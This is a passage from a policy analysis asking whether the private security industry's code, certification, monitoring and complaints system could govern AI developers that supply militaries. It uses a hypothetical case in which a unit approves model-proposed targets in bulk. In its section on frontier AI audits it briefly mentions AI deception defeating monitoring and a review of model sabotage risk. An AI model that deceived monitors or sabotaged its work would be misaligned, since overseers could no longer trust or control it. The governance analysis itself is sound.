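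These texts are useful for drafting. The Declaration's measures on testing and on switching systems off could easily become duties for suppliers. But the texts are addressed mainly to governments, as the Montreux Document was, and turning that document into the Code took a separate negotiation with companies. *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) proposed repeating this process for cyberspace. States, companies and civil society groups would write a code for those active there, with outside audits like those for security companies. The paper left the content of the rules to the participants.

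### Wording a rule for the targeting case

The developer in the targeting case would probably not have broken the existing Code if it had signed it. Paragraph 20 concerns contracts that a company knows conflict with the rules, and the developer did not know about the bulk approvals. Under paragraph 25, the overseeing body would first have to decide whether the approvals violated the law of war. That law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the unit could argue that separate checks were not feasible during heavy fighting. The body would then have to decide which steps were reasonable for a developer with no access to the network.

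The invented code's rule that a human must decide on each target does little better, because the unit can point to an officer's name beside every approval. A stricter version might read: "An officer shall open each entry, record a reason for approving it, and approve it separately." The system's log could show a breach, since fifty approvals in the same second cannot be separate decisions. An officer could still click fifty times in a minute and paste the same reason into each entry. A minimum time for each entry would make this harder, but any number of seconds would be arbitrary, and an officer can let the time run out without reading anything.

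The most practical wording would put the duty on the developer: "A member shall supply a model for targeting only under a contract that requires separate approval of each target, gives an independent auditor monthly figures on how officers approve them, and allows the member to suspend the model." If the contract lacks any of these terms, the developer breaches the code on the day it signs, and an auditor can establish this from the contract alone. If the figures show officers approving targets in batches of fifty, the auditor can tell the developer. To make the developer act, the code would need a second sentence requiring it to suspend the model if the unit does not stop.

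The developer, however, has a contract only with the integrator, not with the ministry. Under the Code, companies pass its rules down to their subcontractors, whereas an AI developer would have to pass the rules up the chain, first to the integrator and then to the ministry. The ministry would have to agree to release figures from a classified network and to let a supplier switch off part of its targeting system during a war. If the ministry refused, the developer would have to give up the sale to keep to the code.

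## What a certificate proves

Even if the ministry accepted those terms, the developer's other customers would need a way to tell whether it was following the code. In the security industry, customers can look for a certificate. The Association certifies a company only after a private auditor has certified it.

### How a security company gets certified

The company first hires a certification body, a private firm that audits it for a fee. For security work on land, the auditors use PSC.1 or the international counterpart to PSC.1, ISO 18788, which dates from 2015. Both are management-system standards, so neither measures how many people a company's guards hurt. The contract sets out which services, sites and countries the certificate will cover.

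The auditors check documents and visit sites. UKAS (2019), the British accreditation body, lets them visit only a sample of sites if the sites have similar risks and management. It also says they should consider the danger to themselves, the company, its client and local people. This caution is sensible, but it may mean that auditors see least of the places where guards are most likely to shoot.

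The certification body normally returns every year, and the company needs recertification after three years. If someone makes serious allegations, the certification body may carry out a special audit. It must have a policy for suspending or withdrawing certificates, for instance when a company has ignored allegations of abuse.

National accreditation bodies supervise the certification bodies. Before approving one, UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, reads its documents, visits its offices and watches at least one audit. It then watches at least one more each year. UKAS also expects audit teams to understand human rights, either by training their members or by hiring an expert. In 2019 it called human rights "a new area for approved industry standards", and most auditors of management systems had never had to assess human rights.

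Once it has passed this audit, the company applies to the Association. The Association's board had compared the standards with the Code and found gaps, although some governments and companies disagreed (MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt, 2019, *Certifying Private Security Companies*). To cover the gaps, the company must send the Association its audit results, its plans for correcting any faults, and further information on human rights, including how it assesses the risks its work creates for other people. If the Association is satisfied, it issues its own certificate.

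One such certificate, valid from October 2025 to September 2028, went to SGA Security, which works in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. In it, ICoCA (2025) confirms that the company's "systems and policies" fully meet the Code's principles. The wording follows the Association's founding articles.

ICoCA has sometimes promised more. In January 2026, it still told clients on its *Certification* page that a certificate assured them that a company's "procedures and practices" complied with the Code. Practices include what guards do at a checkpoint at night, which an auditor on a yearly visit rarely sees. In a later version of the page, ICoCA says that assurance about practices comes instead from its continuing oversight, including monitoring, reporting and complaints.

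### Companies without a certificate

Fewer than half of the Association's 177 companies are certified. At the end of October 2025, ICoCA counted 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates.

A transitional member has promised to get certified by a deadline. The Association has reviewed its policies and procedures, but the company does not yet need a certificate from an outside auditor. NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, became a transitional member in August 2024 and had until the end of 2026 to get certified (ICoCA, 2024). When the Association created transitional membership, companies were to have at most two years (ICoCA, 2020), but a factsheet gave them three (ICoCA, 2020).

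Affiliates cannot vote and do not need a certificate. Like members, they must follow the Code, assess themselves every year and accept monitoring. A client who sees the Association's name on a company's website therefore has to check which status it has. If an AI code had the same categories, a developer could publicise its affiliation for years without an outside audit.

### What researchers found on certified companies' websites

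MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt wanted to know whether certification led companies to treat respect for human rights as a normal part of their work. They used four kinds of evidence:

- **Their own participation.** They had contributed to the drafting of the Code, the Association's founding articles and both standards. They had also taken part in a British pilot scheme that certified the first companies to PSC.1, and were observers at the Association.
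- **A research project from 2014 and 2015.** It used questionnaires and interviews with governments, companies and civil society groups to study human rights standards and training.
- **Further interviews.** They conducted most of these in October 2017, with people from companies, governments, civil society groups, and law and consulting firms.
- **Company websites.** From February to September 2018 they checked what the 16 companies then certified by the Association had published.

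The standards require companies to publish some of their human rights commitments and to offer outsiders a way to complain. None of the 16 companies met all the indicators that the researchers checked, and one met none of them. Two had no public complaints procedure for outsiders, and seven had one but did not explain the process, such as who would hear a complaint or how long it would take. Five of the procedures were mainly for employees and whistleblowers, although the standards require companies to serve people such as local residents as well.

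Some complaints procedures were available only in English. Others required a written complaint to a head office in another country, and one company's link to its procedure was broken for at least eight months. A villager hurt by a guard would have had little chance of using these procedures.

Several companies certified before 2016 had got worse. Human rights policies and statements of commitment had disappeared from their websites, and two companies no longer displayed their certificates. This counts against MacLeod's earlier hope that PSC.1 might make respect for human rights a habit.

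Private auditors had certified all 16 companies, with MSS Global certifying 11 and Intertek five. Only three certification bodies were accredited for these standards at the time, all by UKAS. The three bodies kept their audit methods secret as a competitive advantage, and neither they nor the companies had to publish the results. The Association could read its members' audit reports but could not share them or see the audit methods.

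Companies and governments also pressed the Association not to check anything that a private auditor had already covered. They cited its founding articles, which require its certification to complement the recognised standards without duplicating their work. As a result, MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt concluded, the Association took the auditors' certificates "largely at face value". The auditors were competing for a small number of clients and had a financial reason to keep them happy.

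The researchers did not reject certification. They thought companies had improved their understanding of human rights and some of their procedures. They wanted better training for auditors and accreditors, more openness about audits, and an Association free to re-examine work that an auditor had approved. They recommended similar safeguards to any other industry considering certification.

MacLeod and van Amstel (2022), in *Private Military and Security Companies and Gendered Human Rights Challenges*, repeated the exercise with the 34 companies certified by January 2021. They had planned to study in detail how companies dealt with harm to women and other gendered harm, but too little information was public. Eight companies had published no human rights documents, and another three had published some but had no human rights policy. Seven had no complaints procedure. Only 13 mentioned sexual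 exploitation, sexual abuse or gender-based violence, although the Code has a paragraph on them and the Association had issued guidance.

The share of companies without a complaints procedure had risen from two in 16 to seven in 34, or from an eighth to about a fifth. The problems seemed especially common among the most recently certified companies, so the earlier criticism had apparently not made the checks stricter. MacLeod worked on both studies, so they are not independent of each other, but anyone with a browser could have repeated them.

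Both studies examined public documents, not conduct in the field. Those documents may not reveal whether a company's guards are violent or whether its liaison officer visits the villages near a mine. Neither study compared certified companies with uncertified ones, so they cannot show whether certification made any company behave better. Their evidence against the auditors is stronger, because a missing web page is about the easiest fault an auditor could find. If auditors overlooked that, there is little reason to trust them on whether guards use force only when they must.

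### The Association's present checks

ICoCA now judges some of the auditors itself. It accepts certificates from 19 certification bodies and says it turns others away because many "do not operate to high, rigorous standards". Seven of the 19 are accredited specifically for one of the recognised security standards, so a national body regularly checks how they apply it.

The other twelve certification bodies are accredited only under ISO 17021, the general standard for such bodies. A national accreditor checks that they are competent and impartial in general, but not that they audit security companies properly. The Association therefore checks their competence itself, partly by interviewing their auditors. This is a change from 2018, when governments and companies discouraged it from looking into auditors' competence.

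ICoCA acknowledges that these twelve certification bodies have less oversight than the other seven and encourages them to seek full accreditation. It accepts them because only four national accreditation bodies accredit certifiers for ISO 18788, a standard that relatively few companies use. Local auditors also make it easier to get certified. When Apave became the first French certification body on the list, ICoCA noted that language and distance had kept some companies from getting certified.

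The Association also examines each applicant's policies and procedures itself, then relies on yearly self-assessments and monitoring. It had certified 85 companies by late 2025, more than five times as many as in 2018. That growth shows companies find the certificate worth having, perhaps because more clients ask for it, but not whether the audits have improved. Certification bodies must still sign contracts to keep sensitive audit information confidential.

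### The certificate that AI developers already hold

AI developers can get a certificate of the same type. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and keep improving how it manages them. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

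The standard does not specify which customers a developer must refuse or which uses it must forbid. A developer that accepts a lawful-use clause could get the certificate as easily as one that rejects it, if it manages the resulting risks in an orderly way.

Other industries have had the same difficulty. MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt cite research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that companies had shifted its focus from environmental targets to management processes. A code for military AI would need to include its limits in the standard itself, or have a body like the Association check them separately.

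### A proposal for deeper audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something more demanding for the companies that build the most capable models. Independent auditors would get access to confidential information, test whether a company's safety and security claims were true, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and might benefit from a market for such audits.

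The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it:

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
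| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | More of the model's workings, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

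Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. The two highest levels might follow in 2027 if enough money went into developing them.

Few assessments had reached even the lowest level. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and worked under confidential contracts that differed between developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

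At AAL-1, auditors take a company's own statements "largely at face value", the phrase MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt used about the Association. But the proposed audit report would have to state its level of assurance, so a buyer would know about the weakness, whereas a security company's client sees only that the company is certified.

### Paying the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have no direct financial stake in the companies they audit and to receive pay that doesn't depend on the result. People who move between an auditor and a developer should wait before working on an audit of their former employer. Even with these rules, an auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

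The small number of leading developers makes it harder for an auditor to avoid depending on any one client. In financial auditing, a common warning sign is one client providing more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If all clients paid equally, an auditor that worked only for the four developers the Pentagon hired in July 2025 would earn a quarter of its fees from each, and it would need at least seven clients to get below 15%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work.

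It also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. UKAS has a similar role in the security industry, but its accreditation did not prevent the failures that MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt found. The new body would have to examine the quality of the audits themselves, as the paper proposes, as well as the auditor's qualifications and procedures.

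### Certifying a model that keeps changing

SGA Security's certificate lasts three years, which is reasonable if a company's training courses and rules on force change slowly. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer may release a new model, and even the same model can behave differently if someone loosens a filter, connects it to a new tool or rewrites its standing instructions.

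If a developer replaced its model every three months and an AAL-2 audit took three months, each certificate would cover the version that had just been replaced. Four audits a year would cost at least $4 million.

The paper proposes checking some things more often than others. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and software would monitor everyday changes continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would be downgraded or flagged for review if one of them changed significantly. Aviation has a comparable rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. In AI, there is no agreement yet on how large a change must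 be to count as significant.

For military work, developers may make special versions of a model for a government customer, with different safeguards, or transfer a model to a data centre that the customer controls. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who examine only the best-known product can miss a riskier one. An audit of the public version of Claude, for example, would not establish how Claude Gov behaves. To test a version on a classified network, auditors would need security clearances and the government's permission.

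The proposal also leaves out companies that only build other firms' models into their own products, which would exclude many integrators. Its risk categories fit the military poorly. They cover misuse by malicious actors and unintended behaviour, but an army's use of a working model for a lawful purpose that the developer's usage policy forbids does not clearly fall under either.

### An audit of the developer in the targeting case

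Suppose the developer in the targeting case has a certificate like the Association's. Before the sale, an auditor found a policy on human control, a contract requiring separate approval of each target, trained staff and a procedure for handling incidents. All of these still exist after the unit starts approving fifty targets at a time. The developer would probably pass its next yearly audit, because its management system has not changed.

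An AAL-1 audit would add a test of the model, which might show how often it proposed the wrong target but not whether officers check the list. At AAL-2, auditors could also gather evidence of the developer's conduct, not just its paperwork. They could find out whether the developer had received the monthly approval figures its contract promised, and what its staff did about them. If an engineer had noticed the bulk approvals and a manager had ignored the warning, interviews or internal records might reveal it.

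Higher levels would add less here than their names suggest. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision at the developer, but would have no right to enter the ministry's network. The button for approving fifty targets at once would be part of the integrator's software, so the integrator could add it without changing the model or anything else the developer's certificate covers.

The code could make the monthly figures a condition of the certificate. If the figures stopped arriving, or showed officers approving targets in batches, the certificate would lapse until the developer suspended the model or the unit changed its practice. The auditor would not need access to the network, and the developer could no longer keep its certificate by avoiding bad news.

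But the ministry would produce the figures, and it has no certificate to lose. It could leave out a unit, or count fifty approvals made with one click as fifty separate decisions. Without access to the system's logs, the auditor could certify only that the developer had received the figures and acted on them.

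## What outside monitors can see

Between audits, the Association monitors its companies itself, as ICoCA's *Monitoring* page describes. Staff respond to each company's yearly self-assessment with advice on what to improve. They also follow news about the companies in several languages, and more than forty civil society groups pass on what they hear locally. The Association visits some sites, as part of a regular plan or because of a complaint or a known problem.

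Apart from the visits, these methods work only if someone else notices a problem and is willing to report it. A company may leave beatings by its guards out of a self-assessment because it doesn't know about them or prefers not to disclose them. Journalists rarely reach remote mines. Local groups hear more, but the Association's 60 civil society members come from only 25 countries. ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) warns that monitoring cannot be just "a remote, top-down exercise conducted at corporate headquarters".

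A guarded site usually belongs to the client, so monitors' visits tend to depend on the client's goodwill. Access seems to be improving. According to ICoCA's minutes, its staff told the board in April 2026 that they were getting many more invitations, including one from the oil company Total in Uganda, which they would not have expected several years earlier.

### Ten employees and 106 territories

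ICoCA's budget for 2025 was 1,893,540 Swiss francs (CHF). ICoCA then had 177 companies, which worked in 106 territories, including some sea areas. The budget comes to about CHF 10,700 per company and has to pay for certification, complaints, training and research as well as monitoring.

According to its 2024 accounts, the Association had an average of no more than ten full-time employees, and staff costs made up 60% of its spending. It spent CHF 77,447 on all travel, less than half of what it paid for its offices. A staff of that size with that travel budget can inspect only a small fraction of the places where the companies' guards work.

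Company fees provided 39% of the Association's income in 2024. Britain gave 26%, Switzerland 22% and the United States 6%. No single company has much financial influence over the Association, because fees depend on revenue and small companies together paid more than 60% of them. But the Association depends heavily on the companies as a group. It lost CHF 265,540 that year, and its reserves fell by more than half, to CHF 236,313. If stricter monitoring drove away a third of the fee income, the Association would lose another CHF 227,000 a year, nearly as much as its remaining reserves.

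The governments that pay for the Association also hire security companies, so they have reasons both to want the monitoring to work and to avoid embarrassment. They can also withdraw their support. The American contribution fell by almost half between 2023 and 2024, and ICoCA's list of funders for 2025 includes Switzerland, Britain and the European Union but not the United States.

Under a 2019 agreement, Switzerland protects the confidentiality of ICoCA's documents. ICoCA says this strengthens its independence, and companies may well be more candid as a result. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the monitoring is. ICoCA plans to publish more about its monitoring and complaints.

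Subcontractors are even harder to monitor, and the Association wants to strengthen oversight of them. If a certified company hires a smaller firm that is not a member, that firm sends the Association no self-assessment, and the Association learns about its guards mainly from the certified company.

### The North Mara review

The most detailed public example of the Association's monitoring is its review at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania. Barrick, a Canadian mining company, owns 84% of the mine and the Tanzanian government owns the rest. People from nearby villages enter the mine and its waste dumps to look for gold, and rights groups have long accused the police who guard the mine of shooting and beating them.

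On 22 April 2024, six UN human rights experts and working groups sent a letter about the mine after receiving allegations of killings, torture, arbitrary arrest and sexual violence. The letter mentioned 12 deaths linked to operations by security forces assigned to the mine, and some of the allegations concerned private security contractors, according to Engineering News' *Allegations of human rights abuses 'unfounded', Barrick Gold tells UNHRC*.

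Barrick (2024) replied that the letter was "replete with misconceptions and inaccuracies", and asked Tanzania's human rights commission to investigate. Barrick later said the commission had found no human rights violations related to security at the mine. But *Reported Violence against Indigenous Kuria by Mine Police* (Coumans 2024) quotes a statement in which the commission confirmed deaths and injuries from clashes between the police and young people who enter the mine. Both accounts could be accurate if the commission thought the police had used force lawfully.

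The private guards at the mine work for SGA Tanzania, a subsidiary of the certified company SGA Security. Because the UN letter named SGA, the Association made its own inquiries. Its staff first interviewed civil society groups that knew the area, then visited the mine from 11 to 13 December 2024. There they interviewed guards, managers, police and local representatives. They also met the regional police commander, went to a community meeting and saw something of the neighbouring villages as they travelled through them.

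In its summary of the review, ICoCA (2024) found no evidence that SGA was breaking any part of the Code. The guards carried no weapons, not even batons. They had instructions to withdraw from confrontations, and none was hurt in 2024. If intruders refused to leave or threatened violence, the guards called the police, who took over. The review did not cover the conduct of the police.

ICoCA's *Due Diligence for Responsible Security in Tanzania* (2025) announced the two-page public summary nine months after the visit. The Association gave a longer report, with recommendations, only to SGA and Barrick. The summary omits how many people the staff interviewed, whether any of them had been injured by the police, and how often a guard's call to the police ended in a shooting. The Association has agreed to visit again.

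### Two readings of the review

The finding may well be right about SGA. The UN letter was unclear about what SGA allegedly did, and most of the allegations from this period concern the police. Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania* (2024) linked police to at least six killings between February and June 2024, and Coumans collected 28 cases of alleged police violence from 2023 and 2024. ICoCA has no authority over a national police force. Unarmed guards who step back are also less likely to kill someone than armed guards who don't. ICoCA also thought that relations with local people were improving, and noted that mine staff could now move freely around the town.

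Barrick also insists that the police are independent. It told Human Rights Watch that it cannot have "any de facto control" over them, and that they enter the mine only when employees' lives are in danger.

Critics describe the police as part of the mine's own security system. RAID, a British group that campaigns on corporate abuses, said in *Investors in Barrick Gold should act to halt violence at Tanzania mine* (2022) that the mine had an agreement with the police for 100 to 150 officers, whom it paid, equipped, housed and fed. In *New killings and assaults at Barrick Gold’s Tanzania mine* (2022), RAID's director dismissed earlier assessments of the mine as "partial" and called for "a truly credible and independent investigation".

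These criticisms predate the Association's visit, but they apply to what it left out. If a guard calls an officer who then shoots a villager, the guard may have fully followed the Code, even though the guard and the officer are part of the same security system. A review of only the guards can therefore clear their employer without establishing whether the mine is any safer for the people who live beside it.

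The Association was also on friendly terms with the companies it was reviewing. Barrick hosted the visit and is one of the Association's observers, although observers paid no fees in 2024. In the same announcement, the Association thanked SGA for inviting it to celebrate the company's fortieth anniversary. In March 2026 it held an award ceremony for SGA in Kenya and spent three days documenting the company's work as an example of good practice, the same amount of time it had spent at North Mara. A more distant inspector would be easier to believe, although none of this proves that the review was biased.

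### The gold certifier in court

The same mine has led to a court case about what a certifier owes to people it has no dealings with. The families of two men killed at the mine in 2019 are suing the London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), a gold-market trade body that certifies refiners as responsible buyers, including one that refines North Mara gold. They argue that the LBMA's certificates gave "authoritative cover" to continuing abuses, according to RAID's *‘Responsible gold’ on trial* (2026). After newspapers wrote about the mine in 2019, companies such as Apple asked the LBMA for reassurance and did not contact the refiner or the mine.

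The LBMA denies liability. It says it has no staff in Tanzania and no control over the mine, and that its scheme was never meant to protect individuals there. Its lawyers also pointed out that no buyer had testified that it was discouraged from making its own enquiries. The High Court heard closing arguments in November 2026. Another 30 people have brought claims that are on hold until the court decides the first two, according to *New allegations of killing and torture by security forces* (2026) by their lawyers, Leigh Day.

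A body that certified AI developers could offer much the same defence, since it would have no staff on the battlefield and no control over the army. If the families win, a certifier might investigate more carefully for fear of being sued. It might also decide that certifying military suppliers is too risky.

### When the customer's demands are secret

At North Mara the Association could at least watch the guards at work and question the police. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has had to assess companies whose government customers or regulators can forbid them to talk. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. Its members promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or want content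 removed.

Every few years, an outside assessor examines each member company of the Global Network Initiative (GNI). The company chooses the assessor from a list the GNI has approved. The assessor reviews the company's policies, then checks whether staff followed them in a selection of real cases, such as a police request for someone's emails. This goes further than a management-system audit because it tests how the company behaved when a government pressured it.

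The assessor's full report is confidential. The GNI's board, which includes companies alongside the other groups, uses it to decide whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time. All three founding companies passed the first full round, whose results the GNI published in January 2014. Five companies passed in 2016 and eleven in 2020. The test is lenient, since a company can make a good-faith effort and still hand over data it should have withheld.

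Secrecy damaged the scheme more than leniency did. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, about the agency's access to data from American technology companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member of the GNI, resigned that October. It wrote in its resignation letter that it was no longer confident the member companies could speak frankly about their privacy and security systems. It blamed the government's secrecy more than the companies, but it would not keep signing joint statements without knowing what they left out.

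Three months later, the GNI acknowledged that its assessors had been unable to examine how the companies responded to the secret national security orders that had caused the scandal, because American law barred the companies from disclosing them. The companies still passed, based on the cases the assessors could see.

Someone inside each internet company knew about the orders, so an assessor with the right clearance and legal permission could have asked that person. But an AI developer may have no employee who knows what a military customer did with its model.

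### What a developer can see

A person or program uses a large AI model by sending a request to the computers that run it, which send back an answer. Whoever operates those computers can log both the request and the answer. Developers can search the logs of their public services for signs of misuse, using software or having staff read some of the exchanges.

On a classified network, the logs normally stay inside the military's system. The developer can read them only if the customer agrees and the developer's own staff have security clearances. The agreements of May 2026 cover networks for information classified up to secret and networks for more sensitive work. Federal News Network reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the tools. The Brennan Center says the public lacks even basic information about the kinds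 of AI systems the Pentagon is adopting.

The developer can see even less when an officer uses its model through an integrator's software, which writes the request to the model. The request might contain fifty intelligence reports and an instruction to list the places they mention, without the officer's name or the purpose of the list. The officer then approves or rejects each place in the integrator's software. So a developer with complete access to its model's logs could read every proposed target and still not know how anyone approved them.

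Biddle found that the Pentagon's 2025 contracts provide for some exchange of information. The developers were also supposed to hold "risk forecasting" exercises to warn the department about dangers that future models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Biddle that the claim behind these exercises was dubious. The exercises are also meant to inform the customer about the model, whereas a code would need the developer to receive information about the customer. The contract would have to give the developer a right to particular records, because a general promise to share data is not enough.

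Developers may have such rights in contracts that outsiders cannot read. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI has argued its agreement with the Pentagon is safer than Anthropic's. With the section on oversight blacked out, a buyer who wants the more careful developer has to rely on the developers' own claims.

### Logs

Usage logs would be the most useful evidence for an auditor, but they are far too long for people to read. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, in its first five months and had written tens of millions of prompts. At one prompt a minute, a full-time auditor would need about 80 years to read ten million of them.

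A random sample can be enough, however. Suppose a targeting system has logged 100,000 approvals, and 1,000 of them were made in batches. The chance that a sample of n approvals includes at least one from a batch is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A sample of 300 entries would have about a 95% chance of including one in which an officer approved a target in the same second as 49 others. The recorded time would show this, and one auditor could check all 300 entries in a few days.

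Auditing a sample of the log works only if the log is complete. If the ministry leaves out the records of a unit that approves in batches, the auditor won't find those approvals, however large the sample. Securing access to all the records therefore matters more for a code than paying for more auditors.

### Cleared auditors and on-site engineers

An auditor with a security clearance could inspect the log and the software that officers use inside the classified network. But the government grants the clearance and can revoke it, so the auditor would depend on the institution whose conduct the log records. The auditor could not publish the evidence. At most, the auditor might be allowed to tell the overseeing body whether the developer had met the code's conditions.

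Even a bare pass or fail from the auditor would be useful, provided the auditor is free to report a failure. The agreement with the ministry should let the auditor do so without asking permission each time. Otherwise the ministry could approve every favourable report and classify the rest. The overseeing body should also treat a missing report as a failure. The GNI's board instead passed companies even though its assessors had not been allowed to examine their most sensitive cases.

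A developer's engineers, like those OpenAI may place with military commands, might see more than an auditor who comes once a year. An engineer who helps officers with the software every day could notice that they never open the entries they approve, which might not appear even in a complete log.

But the engineer's job is to make the system work, and the customer may ask the developer to replace an engineer who raises concerns. The developer also has a commercial reason to avoid learning about breaches. A code could require engineers to report suspected breaches to a manager at the developer with security clearance, and require the manager to act on the reports. It should also protect engineers from being dismissed for reporting. Secrecy laws might still prevent the manager from telling the overseeing body why the developer had suspended its model, or admitting that it should have suspended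 the model when it had not.

### Monitoring the targeting case

The Association's present methods would probably miss the bulk approvals in the targeting case. The developer would honestly report in its self-assessment that it knew of no breach. News tracking would pick up reports of more strikes, but not how officers had approved them. Local groups could count and name the dead but would have no reason to connect the deaths with a particular company's model. If the ministry invited monitors to the unit, the officers would presumably examine each target carefully during the visit.

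The integrator's log would immediately show the bulk approvals. The ministry may have good reasons to keep the targets secret, but an auditor doesn't need to know the targets. The integrator's software could remove the names and locations and release only the number of approvals in each unit and the time between them.

The ministry could still leave a unit out of its figures, so the auditor needs a second count to compare them with. The developer's model could count the targets it proposes without recording anything else about them. If it counted 10,000 in a month and the ministry reported decisions on only 7,000, the auditor could ask for the missing 3,000. Officers may run the same reports through the system twice, which would account for some differences, but a gap that large would be hard to explain.

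The ministry controls the network on which both counts are kept, and it could refuse to release either. If it did, the developer would at least know, before the first strike, that it was selling a model for targeting to a customer that would let no one check how the model was used.

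## Complaints, suspension and expulsion

If the ministry released neither count, the body overseeing an AI code would learn about the bulk approvals only if someone told it. The Association has a complaints procedure for people who have seen or suffered abuse by a security company.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a guard from a certified company breaks a farmer's arm at the gate of a mine. Under ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020), the farmer's complaint must name the company, describe what the guard did, give the place and date, and include a statement that it is true. Someone who fears reprisals can give a description such as "local landowner" or "former employee" instead of a name, if they explain the fear and a representative gives contact details. The staff return an incomplete complaint with an explanation, and the farmer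 may correct it and send it again.

ICoCA has published two different descriptions of who may complain. *The Articles of Association* requires a complaint to come from individuals or their representatives and to allege harm to at least one of those individuals. On its web page *Registering a Complaint*, ICoCA invites complaints from anyone with reason to believe that a company has violated the Code or is about to. A journalist who saw a guard hit a farmer could complain under the second description but not the first.

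The staff then check whether the alleged facts could amount to a violation. They reject complaints that are frivolous, clearly unfounded, or purely about a contract or someone's employment. Breaking an arm may be a crime, so they would also look for a police force or court with jurisdiction and tell the farmer about it. They pause work on the complaint until the board decides whether to refer it to the criminal authorities. A serious allegation can therefore take longer than a minor one, even where the police are unlikely to act.

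If the complaint goes ahead, the staff examine the company's own grievance procedure, which the Code requires to be fair, accessible and effective. These procedures vary. At the Ugandan company NEC, employees complain to the human resources department, in writing or in person, according to NEC Security Services' *Internal and External Complaint and Grievance Procedure* (2026), so a guard with a grievance about pay would be complaining to the employer. ICoCA (2020) has published guidance for companies on accepting confidential complaints and telling people about the procedure.

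If the staff think the company's procedure could resolve the complaint, they have 30 days to tell the farmer about the available options, which can include mediation and the courts. If they find the procedure inadequate, the board may recommend changes to the company. Within 60 days of receiving the complaint, the Association offers the farmer a choice of its own help in settling the dispute, an outside mediator acceptable to both sides, or information about other procedures. The Association can extend both deadlines.

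This procedure never requires the Association to decide whether the guard broke the farmer's arm. The Association cannot award damages, and its staff must stay neutral, so they may not advise or represent the farmer. The board can treat the complaint as addressed once both sides have taken the dispute to another procedure that "may offer an effective remedy", even if the farmer has not yet received anything.

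The board can suspend or expel a company that fails to make recommended changes in a reasonable time or does not cooperate in good faith. A company can therefore keep its membership after a serious assault if it then improves its grievance procedure. But the staff can pass the case to the Association's monitoring process, where the board can demand that the company correct the underlying violation. If the company doesn't, the board must begin suspension proceedings.

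Under the board's voting rule, any three of the four company directors could block an expulsion, sometimes just by not attending. According to the minutes in ICoCA's *Q1* (2026), too few company directors attended in April 2026 for the board to adopt any resolutions, so it had to confirm its approvals by email.

### What victims can get

*Private Security Companies and Human Rights* (Wallace, 2017) assessed the complaints procedure against human rights law, which requires a remedy to offer a thorough and independent investigation, easy access, speed, openness and redress. Wallace found the procedure "far from providing an effective remedy". Victims first had to try other procedures, and anyone who thought the company's procedure was inadequate had to show why, perhaps with expert help. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, does not require applicants to exhaust remedies that are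 likely to fail.

Wallace wrote three years after the Association opened, when it had six staff, and warned that it was too early to judge its long-term effectiveness. But the 2020 procedure still had the features he criticised most, including reliance on companies' own procedures and the lack of power to award compensation.

The Association may send victims to the courts, but these are often little better. Wallace writes that a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, *Kiobel*, led American courts to reject most claims under an old statute that foreigners had used to sue over abuses abroad. A parent company is also usually not liable for what its foreign subsidiary does. In its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the Association says that very few cases of corporate complicity in abuses by security providers have led to successful prosecutions, leaving most victims without justice.

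In August 2025 the Association and seven civil society groups launched an EU-funded project to help local groups in six countries, including Nigeria and Colombia, document abuses and bring court cases. This could help someone like the farmer more than the complaints procedure, because a court can order a company to pay.

### How many people complain

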